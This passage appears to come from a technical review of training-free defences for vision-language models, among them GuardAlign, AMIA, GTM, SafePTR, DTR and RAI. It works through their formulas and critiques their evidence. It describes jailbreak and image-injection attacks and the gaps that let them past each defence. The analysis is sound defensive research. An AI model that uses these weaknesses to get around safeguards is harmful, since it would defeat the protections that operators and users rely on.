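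An operator could easily replace the list with short captions of dangerous objects and scenes. The published results do not show how much the wording matters.

### Moving weight from patches to wordings

GuardAlign gives each patch m a weight a(m) and each wording n a weight b(n). The patch weights add up to 1, and so do the wording weights within each category. The cost of matching a patch with a wording is

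C(m, n) = 1 − cos(x_m, z_n),

so a close match has a low cost.

For each category, GuardAlign then solves an optimal transport problem. AWT, which uses the same technique to classify images, compares it to moving sand with as little effort as possible. Each patch starts with an amount of sand equal to its weight, and each wording must receive an amount equal to its weight. A transport plan T gives the amount T(m, n) that moves from patch m to wording n. The best plan minimises the total cost, Σ T(m, n) C(m, n).

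A small example has two patches, a knife and a table, and two wordings from one category. The table shows the costs.

| | Wording 1, receives 0.5 | Wording 2, receives 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Knife, holds 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Table, holds 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Let t be the amount that moves from the knife to wording 1. The other three amounts follow from the totals. The knife sends 0.6 − t to wording 2, and the table sends 0.5 − t to wording 1 and t − 0.1 to wording 2. The total cost is

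0.60t + 0.70(0.6 − t) + 0.80(0.5 − t) + 0.75(t − 0.1) = 0.745 − 0.15t.

The cost falls as t rises, but wording 1 can receive only 0.5. The best plan therefore sends 0.5 from the knife to wording 1, 0.1 from the knife to wording 2, and 0.4 from the table to wording 2. Its total cost is 0.67.

Larger problems need a faster method, and GuardAlign uses Sinkhorn iterations. The algorithm starts with the table of values exp(−C(m, n)/ε), where ε is a small positive number. It rescales each row to sum to its patch's weight, then each column to sum to its wording's weight. Rescaling the columns changes the row sums slightly, so the algorithm repeats both steps until all the sums match the weights. With ε = 0.1, the columns in the example add up to 0.59 and 0.41 after the first row step. The iterations eventually send about 0.39 from the knife to wording 1, compared with 0.5 in the exact plan. A smaller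 ε would bring the result closer to the exact plan.

Optimal transport differs from matching each patch with its closest wording because its fixed totals prevent all the patches from being matched to the same one. In *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024), optimal transport raised a measure of variety among the matched descriptions from 1.70 to about 2.33. That variety helps for naming the different parts of an object, but it is less obviously useful for finding harm, because the method must assign each patch's full weight to the wordings of every category, even if the patch shows a bare wall.

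### What the printed formulas imply

GuardAlign adds up each patch's transport costs over all the categories and wordings:

d(m) = Σ T(m, n) C(m, n).

It treats a patch as unsafe if d(m) is at most 0.42, and sets its pixels to black. In the example, the knife scores 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.37, and the table scores 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Both are below the threshold, but the table's lower score rates it as more unsafe than the knife, even though it matches both wordings less well.

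This happens because a patch always sends out its full weight, so with one category its score is its weight multiplied by its mean cost. In a picture with more patches, a patch with weight 0.4 and mean cost 0.70 scores 0.28, while one with weight 0.1 and mean cost 0.80 scores 0.08. The second patch resembles harm less, but its lower score makes it look more unsafe. Dividing each score by the patch's weight would fix this by giving 0.70 and 0.80.

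The weights themselves raise another difficulty. GuardAlign derives them from entropy, which measures how evenly a patch's match is spread over the categories. With two categories, a patch that matches them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.33, and one that matches them equally has 0.69. According to the text of the paper, patches with low entropy get more weight. The printed formula is

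a(m) = exp(h(m)) / Σ exp(h(m′)),

where h is the entropy and the sum covers all patches. It gives the first patch a weight of 0.41 and the second 0.59, the reverse of the description. With a minus sign before each h, the weights would be 0.59 and 0.41.

The formula in AWT has the minus sign. The earlier paper on CLIP robustness, which has the same lead author as GuardAlign, prints the same plus sign next to a similar sentence about low entropy, so the plus sign is plausibly a misprint carried over from one paper to the next. GuardAlign's appendix does not correct the formula, and the paper does not link to code that could show which version the experiments used.

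Correcting the sign alone could make the detector worse, so the score would need correcting too. The minus sign gives a confident patch more weight and hence a higher score, which makes the detector less likely to mask it, while the printed sign has the opposite effect.

Confidence may also be a poor guide to harm, because GuardAlign's eight categories all describe harmful content, with none for ordinary content. A picture of an assault could match "violent", "harmful", "illegal" and "unsafe" about equally and so have high entropy, while a harmless patch could match one category better than the rest and have low entropy.

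The meaning of the threshold also depends on the number of patches. If all M patches have equal weight, each score is 8/M times the mean cost over the eight categories. The table shows what a threshold of 0.42 then requires.

| Number of patches | Highest mean cost that counts as unsafe | Lowest mean similarity that counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 1.31 | −0.31 |

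With 9 patches, the detector would not mask the knife in the kitchen at its similarity of 0.30. With 16, it would mask only the knife, and with 25, it would mask the whole kitchen.

The code behind the results may well differ from these formulas. Zhu and colleagues report that using more patches lowered the unsafe response rate and left helpfulness stable. If the code had used the printed score and blacked out more of each picture as the number of patches grew, helpfulness should have dropped. Anyone implementing GuardAlign from the paper would first have to decide which sign, score and number of patches to use.

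### Keeping the safety instruction in force

Masking changes only the image, so GuardAlign also adds a safety prefix to the user's text, instructing the model to give a harmless, ethical, legal and responsible answer. Zhu and colleagues found that attention to such a prefix declines in deeper layers, which could explain why a model sometimes starts with a refusal but then gives the harmful answer.

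GuardAlign therefore strengthens attention from the question to the prefix in the decoder's middle layers. Each token has a query vector q, which determines what it looks for, and a key vector k, which determines how strongly other tokens attend to it. The usual attention score is Z = q · k / √d, where d is the length of the vectors. For a question token and a prefix token, GuardAlign changes it to

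Ẑ = Z × (1 + γ max(0, q · k)).

If q · k = 2, √d = 2 and γ = 1.2, the score rises from 1 to 3.4. If the question token could attend to only one other token, with a score of 1, the prefix token's share of attention would rise from 50% to about 92%. In the tests, the unsafe response rate varied little with the strength γ, staying between 10.31% and 10.63% for values from 1.05 to 1.25.

Causal attention allows this adjustment only if the prefix comes before the question. The paper describes the prefix as coming first, but the printed prefix includes an instruction to answer "the above QUESTION", which would fit a prefix placed after the question. An operator would need to check the order.

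### How much the detector contributes

In the main comparison, the full method had the lowest unsafe response rate for all seven open models on every safety test set. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with ETA as the strongest earlier defence.

| Test set | No defence | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 46.04% | 16.98% | 10.31% |
| MM-SafetyBench, scene and words | 40.46% | 15.83% | 9.65% |
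| FigStep | 58.60% | 7.80% | 3.40% |
| FigStep with a line urging agreement | 62.00% | 22.60% | 15.30% |
| Optimised image with adversarial text | 97.50% | 22.50% | 15.00% |

SPA-VL has 265 harmful test questions, so GuardAlign left about 27 unsafe answers, compared with 45 for ETA and 122 without a defence. The abstract's "up to 39%" matches the relative improvement over ETA. The reduction from the undefended model is about 78%.

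The measured attack success rate depends on how answers are judged. These figures come from a language model trained to assess safety. When Zhu and colleagues instead counted every answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack, the rate on SPA-VL was 32.71% with GuardAlign, 38.87% with ETA and 72.45% without a defence. They caution that this method misjudges some answers, but GuardAlign did better under both methods.

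The gains did not seem to reduce usefulness on ordinary tasks. Accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 78.51% to 79.21%, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to steadier attention to the instruction and the removal of misleading parts of the picture.

The patch detector's contribution is harder to judge because the ablation on SPA-VL has no row for detection alone. The unsafe response rate is 46.04% without either component, 32.12% with attention calibration alone, and 10.31% with both. Adding the detector to the calibration clearly helped, but the detector alone may work less well than the two together.

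The calibration result is less impressive than it looks, because ETA's prefix alone had already reduced the rate to 30.9% on the same model and test set. The conditions differ, but the comparison gives little reason to think that the extra attention does much by itself.

Tests on closed models come closest to measuring detection alone, because GuardAlign's attention adjustment needs white-box access. On SPA-VL, safety scores rose from 7.36 to 7.41 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 7.02 to 7.23 for GPT-4V. On MM-SafetyBench, they rose from 7.15 to 7.28 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 6.97 to 7.06 for GPT-4V. If these scores use the same ten-point scale as the paper's tests on larger open models, the gains are very small. The model-agnostic part of GuardAlign therefore has much weaker support than the full method.

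The ablation also lacks a random-masking control. Blacking out any part of a picture can disrupt an attack, so a lower unsafe response rate does not prove that the detector found the harmful part.

### The argument against plain cosine similarity

Zhu and colleagues argue that their transport score makes no more classification errors than a sum of cosine similarities. They give a proof and a comparison of patches, but neither isolates the benefit of transport.

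The proof considers one patch and one category. A single patch has to send each wording exactly the amount that wording must receive, so only one transport plan is possible and there is nothing to optimise. The transport score becomes

d = 1 − Σ b(n) cos(x, z_n).

This is 1 minus a weighted average of cosine similarities, so the proof compares weighted wordings with unweighted ones. Because the patch's own weight is always 1, the problem with the printed patch score cannot occur.

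Whether weighting helps depends on the weights. Suppose unsafe patches exceed safe ones by 0.3 on average in their similarity to wording 1, but only by 0.1 for wording 2. The proof measures separation as the difference between the average scores divided by their standard deviation, σ for a single similarity. It also treats the similarities as uncorrelated. Equal weights then give

(0.3 + 0.1) / (σ√2) ≈ 0.28/σ.

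Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 raise the separation to 0.32/σ, but the reverse weights lower it to 0.19/σ. The proof simply assumes that entropy weighting usually gives the more useful wordings more weight. If the plus sign in the weight formula is not a misprint, the less useful ones could get more weight. The similarities for ten questions about the same kind of content are also likely to be correlated.

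The last step of the proof has a separate gap. Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper limit on each method's error rate, but the conclusion that the method with the lower limit makes fewer errors does not follow. For example, a method with a limit of 30% could have an actual error rate of 25%, while another with a limit of 50% has an actual error rate of only 10%.

The experimental comparison is more favourable to the transport score. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of safe and unsafe patches was 12.49 with the transport score and 1.12 with cosine distance. This divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. But the transport score also includes the patch weights, so some of the separation may come from them. Comparing it with cosine similarity using the same weights would show what transport adds.

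### One photograph always gets the same mask

GuardAlign's detector does not use the user's request, so a pharmacist and someone planning a poisoning would get the same mask if they uploaded the same photograph of sleeping tablets. The mask would either remove the information the pharmacist asked about or leave visible what the poisoner needs.

Masking may even make some cross-modal harm worse. For example, if a host wants to serve peanuts to a guest with an allergy, a good answer would warn about the crushed peanuts in the photograph. If the detector blacked out the peanuts, the VLM would lose the evidence it needs to give that warning. The safety prefix could still encourage caution, but it cannot restore the missing part of the image.

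The prefix and the attention adjustment act where the decoder combines the image and the question, but like AdaShield's warning, they depend on the VLM to recognise the danger.

The detector also inherits CLIP's sensitivity to small pixel changes. In tests, attackers with full access to CLIP's weights reduced its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 62.1% to 1.1% by changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. A change too small for a person to notice could therefore make CLIP mistake a picture of a weapon for something else.

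### AMIA masks what the question does not need

*AMIA* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does use the user's text to choose patches, but it selects patches that are irrelevant to the text instead of harmful ones. Optimised pixel patterns often stop working when part of the image changes, so *AMIA* tries to disturb the pattern without removing what the VLM needs for its answer.

AMIA cuts the image into 16 patches. A pretrained encoder called VisRAG-Ret, which its developers built to search documents by their appearance, turns each patch v and the request T into vectors. AMIA then computes

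s(v) = cos(φ(v), φ(T)),

where φ is the encoder, and blacks out the three patches with the lowest scores. There is no threshold, so every picture loses three sixteenths of its area, including harmless ones.

The VLM receives the masked picture with an added instruction to state the essential intention of the request in one sentence, with attention to safety, ethics and law, before answering. It produces the statement and the answer in a single run. Stating the intention in words is meant to trigger the safety training that the language model received on text. The method needs no access to the VLM's internal states, so an operator could use it with a closed model, although Zhang and colleagues tested only open ones.

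The table shows the defence success rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. Each cell gives the rate without a defence and then with AMIA.

| Test set | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, scene and words | 23.1% → 43.3% | 27.0% → 50.6% | 31.4% → 42.2% |
| FigStep | 84.0% → 98.8% | 76.2% → 99.0% | 72.0% → 100.0% |
| Optimised images, HarmBench questions | 37.7% → 63.9% | 40.4% → 89.5% | 48.0% → 92.9% |
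| Optimised images, AdvBench questions | 83.8% → 100.0% | 66.2% → 100.0% | 38.8% → 100.0% |

On average, the rate rose from 52.4% to 81.7%. AMIA did best overall, but on MM-SafetyBench with Qwen2-VL-7B, a simple reminder to behave responsibly reached 46.8%, compared with AMIA's 42.2%.

These rates cannot be compared directly with GuardAlign's. For every test set except MM-SafetyBench, a language model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and anything up to 3 counted as a successful defence. An answer that engages with the forbidden request without a warning can still score 3 if it is not glaringly inappropriate. This lenient threshold may explain why undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 84.0% on FigStep here, although more than half of its FigStep answers were unsafe in the GuardAlign tests. For MM-SafetyBench, AMIA's judge was stricter and counted any answer that did not explicitly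 reject the request as a successful attack.

### Random patches protect almost as well

AMIA's ablation includes the control that GuardAlign's lacks. Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on 800 requests combining optimised images with HarmBench questions. They measured ordinary usefulness with MMVP, a set of 300 visual questions.

| Defence | Defence success rate | MMVP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
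| None | 40.4% | 64.3% |
| Random mask | 58.6% | 59.3% |
| AMIA's mask | 60.1% | 62.7% |
| Intention analysis | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Intention analysis and random mask | 88.9% | 58.7% |
| Intention analysis and AMIA's mask | 89.5% | 63.0% |

Choosing patches by relevance instead of at random prevented only about 12 more harmful answers out of 800 without intention analysis, and about 5 more with it. Choosing by relevance did help preserve usefulness. A mask can therefore make a VLM much safer without marking the threat, so AMIA's black patches should not count as threat localisation.

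Most of the improvement came from the intention analysis. Like AdaShield's warning, it could help with cross-modal harm if the VLM can connect the image with the request. But a refusal does not prove that the VLM understood the request. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to avoid paying taxes illegally. Qwen2-VL restates this as a request for advice on avoiding illegal tax payments, then refuses because that would be illegal.

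AMIA's relevance rule can also remove the dangerous part of an image before the VLM analyses the user's intention. If the host mentions a peanut allergy, a patch showing peanuts should resemble the text and stay in the picture. But the poisoner's question about "the taste of this in a drink" does not name the tablets, so a glass elsewhere in the photograph might score as more relevant than the bottle, and AMIA could mask the tablets. The tests did not cover such cases.

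### What each mask removes and leaves

The two rules often select different parts of the same image. The table shows what to expect from each mask alone, based on how it selects patches.

| Kind of input | GuardAlign's mask | AMIA's mask |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful scene | Removes patches that CLIP matches with a harm category | Keeps the scene if the question refers to it |
| Harmful writing | Removes writing that CLIP recognises as harmful, and may miss the rest | Probably removes blank areas before the writing |
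| Optimised pixel pattern | Leaves it unless the affected patches resemble a harm category | Disrupts the part that lies in the three masked patches |
| Cross-modal harm | Leaves ordinary objects, whatever the question | Tends to keep objects the question names, but may hide those it only implies |

AMIA's mask probably contributes little to its strong results on FigStep. FigStep's images show text on a plain background, so the least relevant patches, which the mask covers, are likely to be empty.

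An operator could combine the two approaches by using the request to choose which objects CLIP searches for. A language model could read the host's text, list "peanuts" as something that would make the invitation dangerous, and pass the word to CLIP. The matching patches would then depend on both the picture and the request, and finding them would not require access to the VLM's internal states. The operator could give those patches to the VLM with a warning instead of blacking them out. Neither paper tests this combination, which would fail if the language model did not list the right hazard or CLIP could not recognise chopped peanuts in a small patch.

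## Finding the image tokens that drive an unsafe answer

GuardAlign selects patches by what they look like, and AMIA selects them by how poorly they fit the text. Neither method measures which parts of the image influence the answer. An optimised pixel pattern may determine what the VLM writes even if it sits on a blank wall and resembles no category of harm. An operator with white-box access can look for the visual tokens that push the model towards an unsafe answer, whatever they depict.

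### A few tokens carry the attack

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localization then Neutralization*, studied images whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make the VLM produce a chosen text, such as an invitation to visit a malicious website. They set a short window of visual tokens to zero and moved the window along the sequence. On Qwen2-VL, the attack still worked at most window positions, but its success rate fell sharply when the window covered certain narrow stretches. The attack therefore depended on a small share of the tokens, even though the attacker could change every pixel.

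Repeating this test for every request would take far too many runs. The team's defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), instead estimates each token's influence from gradients, which here measure how a small change to a visual token would affect the model's internal state or output.

### Why the first word can hide the attack

The most direct measure would be the gradient of the probability of the whole unsafe answer, but it is slow to compute for long answers. Using only the first token is much faster and works well if the attack changes that token, but a harmless answer and the attacker's text may both begin with the same token, such as "I".

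Suppose only one other token competes with "I", and let z be the difference between their logits. The probability of "I" and the slope of its logarithm are

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and d(log p)/dz = 1 − p.

The slope falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the gradients for all visual tokens nearly vanish. The small gradients that remain reflect why the model begins with "I", which it would also do for the clean image. They are little help in identifying the tokens that make it continue with the attacker's text.

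### A score from the hidden state

GTM therefore looks at h₁, the last layer's hidden state at the position where the VLM predicts the first token of its answer. The score of visual token e(j) is

s(j) = ‖∇ ‖h₁‖ ‖,

where ‖h₁‖ is the length of the hidden state and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to e(j). A token scores highly if a small change to it could make h₁ much longer or shorter. One forward pass produces h₁, and one backward pass produces the scores of all the tokens. GTM sets the top 5% to zero, and the VLM answers from what is left. Masking more than 5% brought little extra safety and reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

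A token that can change only the direction of the hidden state h₁, and not its length, scores zero, even though a change in direction can also change what the model writes. For example, if h₁ = (3, 4), its length is 5. A change to one token that moves h₁ by (0.03, 0.04) adds 0.05 to the length, while an equally large move at a right angle, (−0.04, 0.03), leaves the length almost unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, up to a small error, their score ranks the tokens in the same order as the gradient of the whole attack. The proof assumes that the first token is almost certain and the same as for the clean image, that the attack changes the visual tokens only slightly, and that the model is nearly linear around them. It also assumes that the direction of change in h₁ that favours the rest of the attacker's text is the direction of h₁ itself, which the design of a decoder does not guarantee.

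Another problem is that the proof assumes the answer's later tokens depend on the image mainly through h₁. In a standard decoder, the last layer's state at one position is used only to choose the next token, and later tokens get information about the image through the states in lower layers. The score may still correlate with the attack's influence, but the proof does not show that it must.

The test closest to the theorem's conditions gave one of GTM's weaker results. When the attack changed the first token, masking by either the output-based score or the hidden-state score left an attack success rate of 0.91%. When the first token stayed the same, the rate was 30.91% with the output-based score and 24.55% with the hidden-state score. If each figure covers 110 attacks, as the percentages suggest, masking by the hidden-state score stopped seven more attacks, but 27 still succeeded.

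### GTM's results

The table gives attack success rates. Where a row covers several settings, it gives the range.

| Attack | No defence | GTM |
|---|---|---|
| Image optimised for one prompt, Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| Image optimised for one prompt, Phi-3-Vision-4B | 99.1% | 1.6% |
| Image optimised for one prompt, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| Image that forces a fixed text, limited pixel changes | 100% | 0.9% to 5.5% |
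| Image that forces a fixed text, large moving patch (320 pixels) | 48.2% | 13.6% |
| Image optimised to obtain harmful answers | 68.2% to 97.3% | 0.0% to 0.9% |
| Image and text attacked together (BAP) | 30.9% | 20.9% |
| Image and text attacked together (UMK) | 98.2% | 24.6% |
| Image and text attacked together (JPS) | 99.1% | 10.0% |

The abstract of *Localize and Neutralize* on the ICML 2026 conference page claims near-zero success rates for both prompt injection and multimodal jailbreaks. The last three rows do not support this for attacks that also alter the text. ECSO, which answers from a description of the image, left a 10.0% attack success rate on both UMK and JPS, which is lower than GTM's rate on UMK and equal to it on JPS. GTM masks only visual tokens, so the attacker's text stays in place.

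GTM had almost no effect on MM-Vet, the test of ordinary visual questions. DiffPure, which regenerates the image with a diffusion model to remove the pattern, stopped all the attacks that forced the VLM to output a chosen text, but it damaged writing in images. When asked to add the prices of two bottles of wine, the VLM gave the correct total of $249.98 with GTM but an incorrect total of $233.98 with DiffPure.

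GTM zeroes 5% of the visual tokens in every image, so it neutralises attacks without detecting them. Zhang and colleagues did not compare GTM's choice of tokens with a random 5%, but the moving-gap test gives some evidence that the choice matters, because zeroing tokens in most other places did not stop the attack.

### SafePTR removes tokens for two layers

*SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested in which layers harmful tokens have their effect by removing the attacking image or text from a few neighbouring layers at a time and checking whether the attack still worked. The most vulnerable layers were 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, and 4 and 5 in DeepSeek-VL2.

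Their defence, Safe Prune-then-Restore (SafePTR), adds a short instruction to answer safely and refuse harmful requests. In the vulnerable layers, it compares every token's hidden state v with the instruction's hidden state r:

distance = 1 − cos(v, r).

SafePTR removes the most distant 10% of the visual tokens and, separately, the most distant 10% of the text tokens. A parallel branch runs the same layers on the complete request. After the vulnerable layers, SafePTR uses this branch to put the removed tokens back, so that later layers can use the whole picture. (The printed formula takes the removed tokens from the branch that no longer contains them, so anyone implementing it would have to swap the two sets.)

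The table gives attack success rates and MM-Vet scores, first without a defence and then with SafePTR.

| Model | JailbreakV-28K | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.7% → 0.9% | 52.3% → 1.2% | 51.0% → 1.6% | 30.3 → 32.3 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 58.3% → 6.4% | 44.7% → 8.0% | 53.4% → 3.6% | 18.1 → 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 72.7% → 2.4% | 59.4% → 3.5% | 54.4% → 0.4% | 51.3 → 53.0 |

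Overall MM-Vet scores rose slightly, but DeepSeek-VL2's score for reading text in images fell from 56.7 to 49.9. Putting the tokens back is important for usefulness, because LLaVA's MM-Vet score dropped to 24.5 with removal alone.

These results are strong, but the evidence that SafePTR removes specifically harmful tokens is weaker. Distance from a safety instruction is an odd measure of harm, since harmless content such as a wine label also has little in common with such an instruction. Chen and colleagues found that successful attacks were on average further from the instruction than failed ones, but for MiniGPT-4 on FigStep the two averages differed by only 0.02.

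They also attribute unsafe behaviour to fewer than 1% of the tokens, though their own figures for DeepSeek-VL2 are 1.25% and 1.66%. On LLaVA, removing the most distant 2.5% of tokens still left attack success rates of 39.4% on FigStep and 43.6% on MM-SafetyBench. It should have stopped nearly all attacks if the distance score identified the tokens responsible. Removing 5% lowered the rates to 4.2% and 3.3%. The attacks seem to depend on more tokens than claimed, or the score ranks some of the important ones too low.

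### Dynamic Token Reweighting and the key-value cache

A VLM stores a key vector and a value vector per layer for each earlier token in a key-value cache, so that it does not have to process the whole request again for every new token of an answer. GuardAlign's attention adjustment also uses the key vectors. The value vectors hold the information that later tokens take from earlier ones. Reducing or deleting a visual token's entries makes every later token rely less on that part of the image.

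Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Dynamic Token Reweighting*, use the cache as a defence. Dynamic Token Reweighting (DTR) gives each visual token a weight between 0 and 1. To choose the weights, it needs a direction d in the hidden states that leads from harmful requests to harmless ones, which the team computed from 32 text requests of each kind. DTR then minimises

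L(α) = f(α) · d / ‖d‖ + λ ‖f(1) − f(α)‖,

where α is the list of weights, f(α) is the last prompt token's hidden state with those weights, and f(1) is the state with every weight at 1. Lowering the first term makes the request look more harmful to the model, so the model is more likely to refuse. The other term penalises large changes to the state, with λ = 0.1.

If the first term is 2 for an attack, and reweighting lowers it to 0.5 while moving the state by a distance of 3, L falls from 2 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8, so the new weights are better. If an ordinary request also starts at 2 but the same movement lowers the first term only to 1.8, L rises to 2.1, so the original weights are better. The method relies on the assumption that reweighting can make disguised attacks look harmful much more easily than it can make ordinary requests look harmful.

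DTR takes four optimisation steps and then deletes the tokens with the lowest weights. Its optimiser, AdamW, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At the published rate of 0.01, four steps would lower a remaining token's weight only from 1 to about 0.96. Yet the protection was almost the same whether DTR deleted no tokens or half of them. Many small reductions may together provide the protection, or the experiments may have used other settings.

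On HADES, the strongest attack combined a generated scene, writing and a pixel pattern. DTR cut its success rate from 56.9% to 15.9% on a LLaVA model built on Llama 2, and from 80.8% to 9.1% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. AdaShield's fixed warning did almost as well, at 17.6% and 10.3%, but DTR interfered less with ordinary use. On MM-Vet, the Llama 2 model scored 50.3 for recognition with or without DTR, but 36.2 with AdaShield. DTR did reduce the mathematics score from 29.2 to 23.8, a larger loss than the "negligible" one that Jiang and colleagues describe.

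### Risk Awareness Injection strengthens the warning

GTM, SafePTR and DTR all suppress visual tokens, whereas *Risk Awareness Injection* (RAI) makes the danger more prominent. It builds on the observation that the visual tokens of successful attacks lie too far from the model's unsafe concepts to trigger a refusal.

RAI takes the language model's own vectors for nine words or labels: violence, illegal, sexual, hateful, cybercrime, misinfo, fraud, self-harm and weapons. Before the first decoder layer, it computes the cosine similarity s between each visual token v and each word vector u. Wherever s exceeds a threshold, RAI adds the word to the token:

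v′ = v + s · u / ‖u‖.

If v = (3, 4) and u = (0, 1), then s = 4/5 = 0.8 and v′ = (3, 4.8). The token keeps its original content and moves towards the unsafe word. Real similarities are much smaller. In the paper's diagram, the similarity for "fraud" is 0.08, so the added vector has a length of 0.08, and its effect depends on the length of the visual token's vector.

Changing 0.5% to 1% of the visual tokens was enough on Qwen2-VL-7B. Changing a larger share, or adding the words in deeper layers, improved safety little and harmed perception. On MM-SafetyBench, the average attack success rate fell from 49.4% to 4.7% for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 49.4% to 3.6% for LLaVA-1.6-7B and from 7.5% to zero for Qwen3-VL-8B. MM-Vet scores fell by at most 0.4 points on the three models tested.

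The comparison with other defences on MM-SafetyBench is unreliable. For each model, the attack success rates with CoCA, ECSO, AdaShield and ShiftDC are respectively 0.90, 0.92, 0.45 and 0.30 times the undefended rate in almost every category. Independent tests would not produce such a pattern. RAI's own results for DeepSeek-VL-7B are also a fixed multiple of the undefended rate, 0.153. Some of the rates do not correspond to a whole number of successful attacks. For one kind of malware request, the undefended rate of 2.27% matches one success in 44, but the table gives CoCA 2.04%, which would be less than one success.

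RAI's results for Qwen2-VL-7B are the most credible of the set because they correspond to whole numbers of requests. Even these results depend on a long system prompt that lists six kinds of forbidden content and tells the model to refuse. All the models received this prompt, so it does not explain the difference between RAI and no defence, but the injected words may work less well in a service without it.

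### When to suppress and when to amplify

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a bomb and asks, "How do I make this?" If a defence suppresses the image tokens that show the bomb, the VLM may lose the information it needs to interpret "this". It might then describe how to build a lamp, which is harmless but does not answer the request or address the danger. Strengthening the tokens' connection to "weapons" instead makes the model more likely to refuse.

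Jiang and colleagues observed the same difference when they removed tokens by DTR weight. The VLM refused more often when they removed the low-weight tokens, but often gave harmless answers without refusing when they removed the high-weight tokens, which carried the content of the picture. A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that the model recognised the danger or that it could not see it. The second possibility may explain some of SafePTR's success on FigStep, where removing part of the writing could make the request unreadable.

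The choice between suppressing and amplifying image tokens matters most when the user means no harm. Suppressing the peanuts in the host's photograph would remove the evidence for a warning, as GuardAlign's mask could. Amplifying them would be better in principle, but RAI would need a word list that depends on the question, because its nine words cover harms such as violence and fraud, which peanuts do not resemble.

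When an image contains an optimised pixel pattern, the influential tokens should be removed instead of amplified. Suppose a user openly asks for instructions to break into a computer network and attaches a landscape with such a pattern. The text is already harmful, and the pattern stops the model from refusing. Removing the influential tokens lets the model respond to the text as it normally would. Amplifying them would help little, because the pattern need not resemble any unsafe word, and strengthening the attacker's signal could make the attack more effective.

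An operator does not know which kind of image has arrived, and an attacker can put a pixel pattern on a photograph of a weapon. For such an image, it would make sense to suppress the pattern first and then strengthen the weapon's tokens. None of these papers tests this order, and it would work only if the suppression step left the weapon's tokens intact.

### Heads that read misleading text

Text in a picture can also mislead a model about what the picture shows. If someone sticks the word "Goose" on a photograph of a cat, CLIP usually classifies the cat as a goose. A "sweets" label on a bottle of sleeping tablets might similarly hide the danger from every component that relies on the image encoder.

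In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trace this error to particular attention heads in the encoder. Each layer has several heads, which run separate attention operations in parallel. The method identifies the heads that respond to writing, but it does not mark an area in the image.

To examine a head, the method picks a random direction u in its vectors and measures how strongly each patch j points that way, V(j). With attention A(j) on patch j, the head passes on the total F = Σ A(j) V(j). The effect of attending slightly more to patch j is

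A(j) × (V(j) − F).

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the patch with the word and 40% to the cat, with V values of 2 and 0.5. Then F = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4. Each patch's effect is its attention weight times the difference between its V value and F, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the word and 0.4 × (−0.9) = −0.36 for the cat. In this direction, then, the head mainly passes on the word. Heads that consistently show this pattern on images with added text are the ones to change.

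Most random directions don't correspond to a meaningful concept, but testing many takes little compute and avoids training a separate network to find the ones that do. If each direction has a 5% chance of revealing the text signal, 59 directions give a 95% chance that at least one does. The search works better within a single head than across the whole encoder because a head's vectors have fewer dimensions and mix fewer concepts.

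In a VLM, the defence sets the output of the text-reading heads to zero. Liu and colleagues report that this substantially improved several VLMs' answers on RIO-Bench, which asks questions about images containing misleading writing. For object classification with CLIP, they redirected the heads' attention instead, and report better results than earlier defences, including ones that require training. Both tests measure whether answers are correct rather than whether they are safe. Weakening a model's ability to read could stop some harmful written requests, but it could also stop a patient from getting help with a medicine label. An operator would need to test the method on documents and labels before using it.

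### What each method needs

These defences train no weights, and none works with a closed commercial model. The times below come from different machines and tests, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Method | Access | What the operator sets | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTM | Visual tokens, hidden state, gradients | Share of tokens to mask | 3.28 s → 3.50 s |
| SafePTR | Hidden states of all tokens | Vulnerable layers, share to remove, safety instruction | 3.52 s → 3.67 s |
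| DTR | Hidden state, gradients, cache | Harmful and harmless examples, λ, number of steps | 3.65 s → 4.01 s |
| RAI | Visual tokens, word vectors | Unsafe words, threshold | 2.35 s → 2.66 s |
| Text-reading heads | Image encoder's attention heads | Which heads to switch off | – |

The last method needs no access to the decoder, but it does require control of the encoder inside the VLM.

### A token is not a clean image region

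GTM, SafePTR, DTR and RAI all produce a score for every visual token. Laid over the photograph, these scores may not show where the threat is, because a visual token describes more than the patch at its position. In every layer of CLIP's image encoder, each patch can receive information from all the others, because the encoder, unlike the decoder, has no causal order.

A simplified encoder with two patches shows how much a signal can spread between them. One patch contains a knife and the other a bare wall, so the knife signal starts at 1 in the first and 0 in the second. In each layer, a patch takes 70% of its new value from itself and 30% from its neighbour.

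| | Knife patch | Wall patch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the encoder | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| After one layer | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| After two layers | 0.58 | 0.42 |

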